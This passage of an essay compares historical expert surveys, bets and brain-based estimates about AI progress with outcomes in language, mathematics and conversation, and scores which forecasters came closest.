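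This explains why we have chatbots that speak fluent English but few useful household robots. It is less helpful for comparing conversation with mathematics. The essay suggests roughly estimating how much evolution has refined a skill by comparing the best people with the typical person after equal practice. A large gap suggests that evolution has refined the skill little, so machines should catch up early. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, while nearly every adult can hold a conversation. By this test alone, mathematics should have come first.

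It probably did not because people have written far more ordinary text than detailed proofs. Epoch AI said the only obstacle to automating the abstract parts of mathematics was a lack of good data, and expected developers to overcome it by paying experts and generating synthetic examples. It correctly forecast that mathematics would be among the next skills AI mastered, though this was easier to predict than it would have been a few years earlier, because AlphaProof had already reached silver-medal standard.

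An account that can use either evolution or data as an explanation can be made to fit almost any order of skills after the fact. Voice conversation partly tests it. Tone of voice and the timing of replies are probably much older than grammar, and the voice systems that Li and colleagues tested failed on both, even though systems had already passed in typed conversation. That fits the paradox, but the failure could equally come from training on text, which contains neither. If voice systems were still poor after training on vast amounts of recorded conversation, the evolutionary explanation would look much stronger.

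### Which methods experts expected to work

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 people who replied in 2012 and 2013 could choose as many approaches as they liked.

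| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29.0% |
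| Another method that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems built on formal logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The three leading choices all involve understanding how minds or brains work and building something similar. (An integrated cognitive architecture combines parts such as memory, perception and planning in a single design.) Language models instead combined the next three choices: neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. The experts had only slightly less confidence in these than in understanding the mind.

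They disagreed most about whole brain emulation. At two conferences on general AI, 46 per cent of respondents chose it, but none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers did. The most cited researchers have been right so far, although people who have succeeded with standard methods may also be inclined to dismiss the alternatives. Respondents' choice of approach, including emulation, had no clear relation to when they expected human-level AI.

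It is debatable whether support for neural networks counts as support for imitating the brain. These networks began as a model of brain cells, but few of the people who later made them larger were trying to copy the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked a smaller group directly how much the first human-level AI would resemble a brain. Of 32 people at a conference in Oxford, eight expected it to be extremely close to biology, as an emulation would be. Twelve expected it to take substantial inspiration from biology, and another twelve thought it would resemble a brain only as a plane resembles a bird. These numbers do not differ significantly from an even split. Either of the last two groups could now cite language models as support for its view.

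An earlier poll shows how strongly people connected AI with understanding the brain. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research. About half of respondents thought that within 50 years we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Only 19 per cent thought machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then. Most of these researchers evidently did not expect machines to get far before brain science did, but machines learned to converse and prove difficult theorems before neuroscientists agreed on what the cortex does.

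The economist Robin Hanson made perhaps the boldest forecast in favour of emulation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he predicted that computers would match the brain within about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if not. We can't yet tell whether he was right, because he was predicting computers that can do everything a brain does. But a method that doesn't emulate the brain has advanced much faster than we would expect from his longer estimate.

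### Language tasks and mathematics tasks

The best record of expert forecasts comes from a series of surveys associated with the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, of 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do several tasks. The paper combines these estimates to find the year by which the group gave AI an even chance of doing each task.

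| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Reached by about then for widely used languages |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human staff | 2024 | Unclear |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Within reach of language models by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
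| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Major new theorems in 2026, but people still chose most of the problems |

The Putnam is a notoriously difficult contest for university students in North America. DeepSeekMath-V2, which had learned from graded proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, while the best student scored 90. It had much more computing time than a student would, but the survey question did not limit computing time.

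The respondents were therefore about right on language, but their forecast for the Putnam was some 25 years too late. They had expected AI to succeed at the Putnam 24 years after the school essay, and the actual gap was about two years.

Epoch AI's essay argues convincingly that people make this mistake because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. In the 2016 survey, the tasks that respondents placed furthest in the future included writing a bestselling book, winning the Putnam and doing mathematical research, which only exceptional people can do. They expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop worker within about six years.

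Researchers in later surveys gave different dates, but the pattern was the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 one. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the average date moved only one year earlier. Although GPT-4 was already available, respondents still expected machines to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove publishable theorems and 27 years, until 2050, to solve problems as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years after the survey.

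Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over completely, and the largest group of answers named jobs in computing and mathematics. Respondents may have chosen these jobs because they knew them best, or because they knew how much of the work benchmarks don't cover.

The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal, which limits what we can conclude from these surveys. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability expected machines that could outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while people asked to give a probability for a given year expected them in 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. But even halving a forecast of 27 years would not bring it down to three.

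An event should happen before its even-odds date about half the time, so one early success does not prove a forecaster wrong. Forecasts made at lower probabilities are a better check. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a group of 18 researchers typically gave machines only a one-in-ten chance of doing well in the Putnam within 15 years. Machines did so in less than ten years. The researchers' even-odds estimates ranged from five years to 1,000, and a quarter were about 11 years or less. Some researchers were therefore nearly right, which the average does not show.

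A much smaller poll came closer to the true gap. Müller and Bostrom report that 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI gave median dates of 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. If the Riemann proof counts as research of that quality, both dates were 15 to 20 years too late, but the respondents were right to put the two achievements close together. That could easily be luck, because so few people were polled.

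### Odds and bets

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and a little over half by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent in June 2022, three years ahead of their forecast.

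Minerva was a language model trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It did not practise with a proof checker or learn by trial and reward. The first big surprise in this period therefore came from imitating people, and it came in mathematics, where the common view gave alien methods the advantage.

Later in 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI safety, compared their odds that an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected progress to be fairly smooth, gave about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps, gave at least 16 per cent. It happened in July 2025. We can score the forecasts with the same loss that developers use for language models:

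−ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 and −ln 0.16 ≈ 1.83.

Yudkowsky did better, but both thought gold was unlikely. The result favours his forecast by a factor of two, which is weak evidence for his wider theory of how AI develops. Someone who started with even odds between the two views should, from this event alone, have moved only to a two-in-three chance that his was right.

The best-known bet on conversation is still running. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In 2017 Kurzweil told IEEE Spectrum that by 2029 computers would match people in every area where people were still ahead. GPT-4.5's success does not settle the bet, because the bet's rules are much harder to meet. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine has to fool at least two of the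 judges and seem at least as human, on average, as two of the three people.

Jones and Bergen's results make Kurzweil's side look much better than it did in 2002, but their longest games lasted only 15 minutes. In a two-hour conversation, a prepared judge would have time to check whether a story stays consistent and to try the tricks that worked in the shorter games. Even two hours would not test long acquaintance, which takes weeks.

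Others shared Kapor's doubts. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of deep learning, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that machines might need another 20 to 50 years to read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. He said that current techniques were not strong enough for the hard problems in language. People still dispute whether language models understand what they read, but anyone relying on his doubts would have underestimated how well they would converse. Ruchir Puri of IBM suggested that machines might lack caring and empathy for a long time. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that people rated an AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers, though this doesn't show that the AI cared.

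### What supporters of brain data expected

The forecast for training on brain recordings is hard to score because its main supporters gave no date. In *WBE and DRL*, Branwen predicted only that a network trained to imitate brains could well reach AGI long before anyone emulated a brain. Neither has happened, so the prediction remains untested.

The hardware forecast was more specific. Branwen noted that starspawn0 often referred to the work of Mary Lou Jepsen, a former Facebook engineering executive who had founded Openwater to build a wearable device with the abilities of a large MRI machine. Slashdot's *Former Oculus Exec Predicts Telepathy Within 10 Years* reported in July 2017 that she expected people to communicate by telepathy within a decade. That deadline is now less than a year away. Even the supportive *AR Might Be the Key to BCI and Eventually Emulation* describes the necessary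 advances in precise scanning from outside the skull as "yet-unrealized".

Some of the early results also turned out to be wrong. In a Reddit discussion of the idea, Branwen, posting as gwern, pointed to *Training on the Test Set?*, a 2018 reanalysis of experiments that claimed to recognise pictures from EEG recordings and to use the recordings to build a better image classifier. The original researchers had shown all the pictures of one kind together, for example every dog in a single block. Because EEG signals drift over time, a program could learn which block a recording came from without learning anything about dogs. When other researchers showed the pictures in mixed order, the method failed. Replacing the brain data with random codes produced an equally good classifier.

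Branwen still thought the idea was sound. He asked readers to compare the field with deep learning in 2008 instead of 2018, since researchers had put far less effort into it than into standard methods. If we treat this as a timetable, which he did not suggest, research using brain data in 2026 should be where deep learning was in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Brain-tuning has improved small speech models, but it has produced nothing comparable to AlphaGo.

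A sceptic in the same discussion was more accurate. He thought the models reproduced brain activity too crudely to do much hard thinking on new problems. Better scanners might change this, he thought, but he would bet against it. He also thought the research might lead to excellent lie detectors within several years.

The forecast assumed that cheap, precise scanners would soon supply plenty of data, which has not happened so far. Language models learned ordinary conversation without brain recordings, which disproves any suggestion that machines need them for that. The speech experiment by Moussa and colleagues gives some support to the premise that recordings contain something useful beyond the accompanying words or sounds. Nobody has tested whether a very large collection of recordings could teach the social skills that text leaves out.

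### Dating AI by comparison with the brain

People have also used the brain to estimate when AI will arrive, whatever method produces it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to calculate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He then extended the trend in computing power and concluded that machines would reach that speed by about 2010, which was also when he expected strong AI. His hardware forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since Japan's Earth Simulator supercomputer was already faster than that in 2002, but strong AI did not follow.

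Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that such estimates cannot work. Let C(t) be the computing power available at time t, K(t) what researchers know about building intelligent programs, and R(K) the computing power they would need with that knowledge. AI arrives at the first time when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Moravec could extrapolate C but could not predict K, and nobody knows R. The brain shows that one design works with a certain amount of computing, but researchers may need far more if they know less than what is built into the brain's design, or far less if they find a better one. Neurons are slow and noisy, so matching their number of operations may not be a sensible target. According to Yudkowsky, ignorance of any one of these three quantities is enough to ruin the forecast.

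Moravec's comparison left out the computation needed for learning. A person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so at 10¹³ operations per second their brain has performed about 10²² operations. A computer that only matched the brain's speed would need 30 years to do the same amount of learning, even if its designers already knew the brain's method. Training a machine in months therefore takes far more computing power than running it.

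Newer brain-based estimates include training. In a 2020 report, the main target of Yudkowsky's criticism, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in several ways how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Her estimate depends less on any single assumption than Moravec's does, but it doesn't show which assumption is right.

Epoch AI still defends brain comparisons. Its essay puts the brain's speed at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and 30 years of learning at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI accepts that forecasts based on these comparisons will always be imperfect, but argues that they can be combined with others, such as projections of recent trends. For a task that machines cannot do at all, there may be no trend to project, and a comparison with the brain may be the only evidence available.

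This reply explains the order in which skills arrive better than it explains the dates. By Epoch AI's own figures, leading systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and use much more data. If those quantities determined the date, machines would already have overtaken people at everything. Epoch AI concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, especially those that evolution refined. That may be a reason to expect mathematicians to face competition before plumbers do, but we can't use it to predict the year.

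### Forecasts still open

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that one quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. If Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof counts as solving the problem, the optimists were right, and AI succeeded 14 years before the deadline. A strict judge might wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute's decision, or object that Alpöge chose the approach.

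Researchers now expect the skills that machines can practise and check to keep improving. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at programming, then mathematics, and eventually at developing AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced programming or research skills for their own use. If they do, the public could learn of new milestones in mathematics only after a delay, as may already have happened with OpenAI's unreleased model.

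The conditions of some older forecasts may now have been met. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level AI within five years. One answer was AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, and another was winning a debate in the style of the Oxford Union. Someone who thinks the 2026 proofs meet the first condition can check that forecast in 2031. The persuasion experiments come close to the second, although the AI faced champion debaters in private text conversations rather than in front of an audience.

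On the brain route, it is too early to judge the forecasts by Schons and others of human emulation in the 2040s, or Byrnes's estimate that a new, brain-like learning method will lead to AGI between 2030 and 2050. The most concrete estimate for brain recordings comes from an anonymous personal blog, A Cosmic Echo, so it deserves little weight. The blogger calculates that training a model to generate EEG signals would take about 84 million hours of recordings, for example from 10,000 people over 500 days, and thinks an AI company could afford this within a few years. But the blogger's inputs, 120 billion units of thought at three per second, seem to give only about 11 million hours. Collecting even that much at the rate Conduit gathered its 10,000 hours would take about 550 years.
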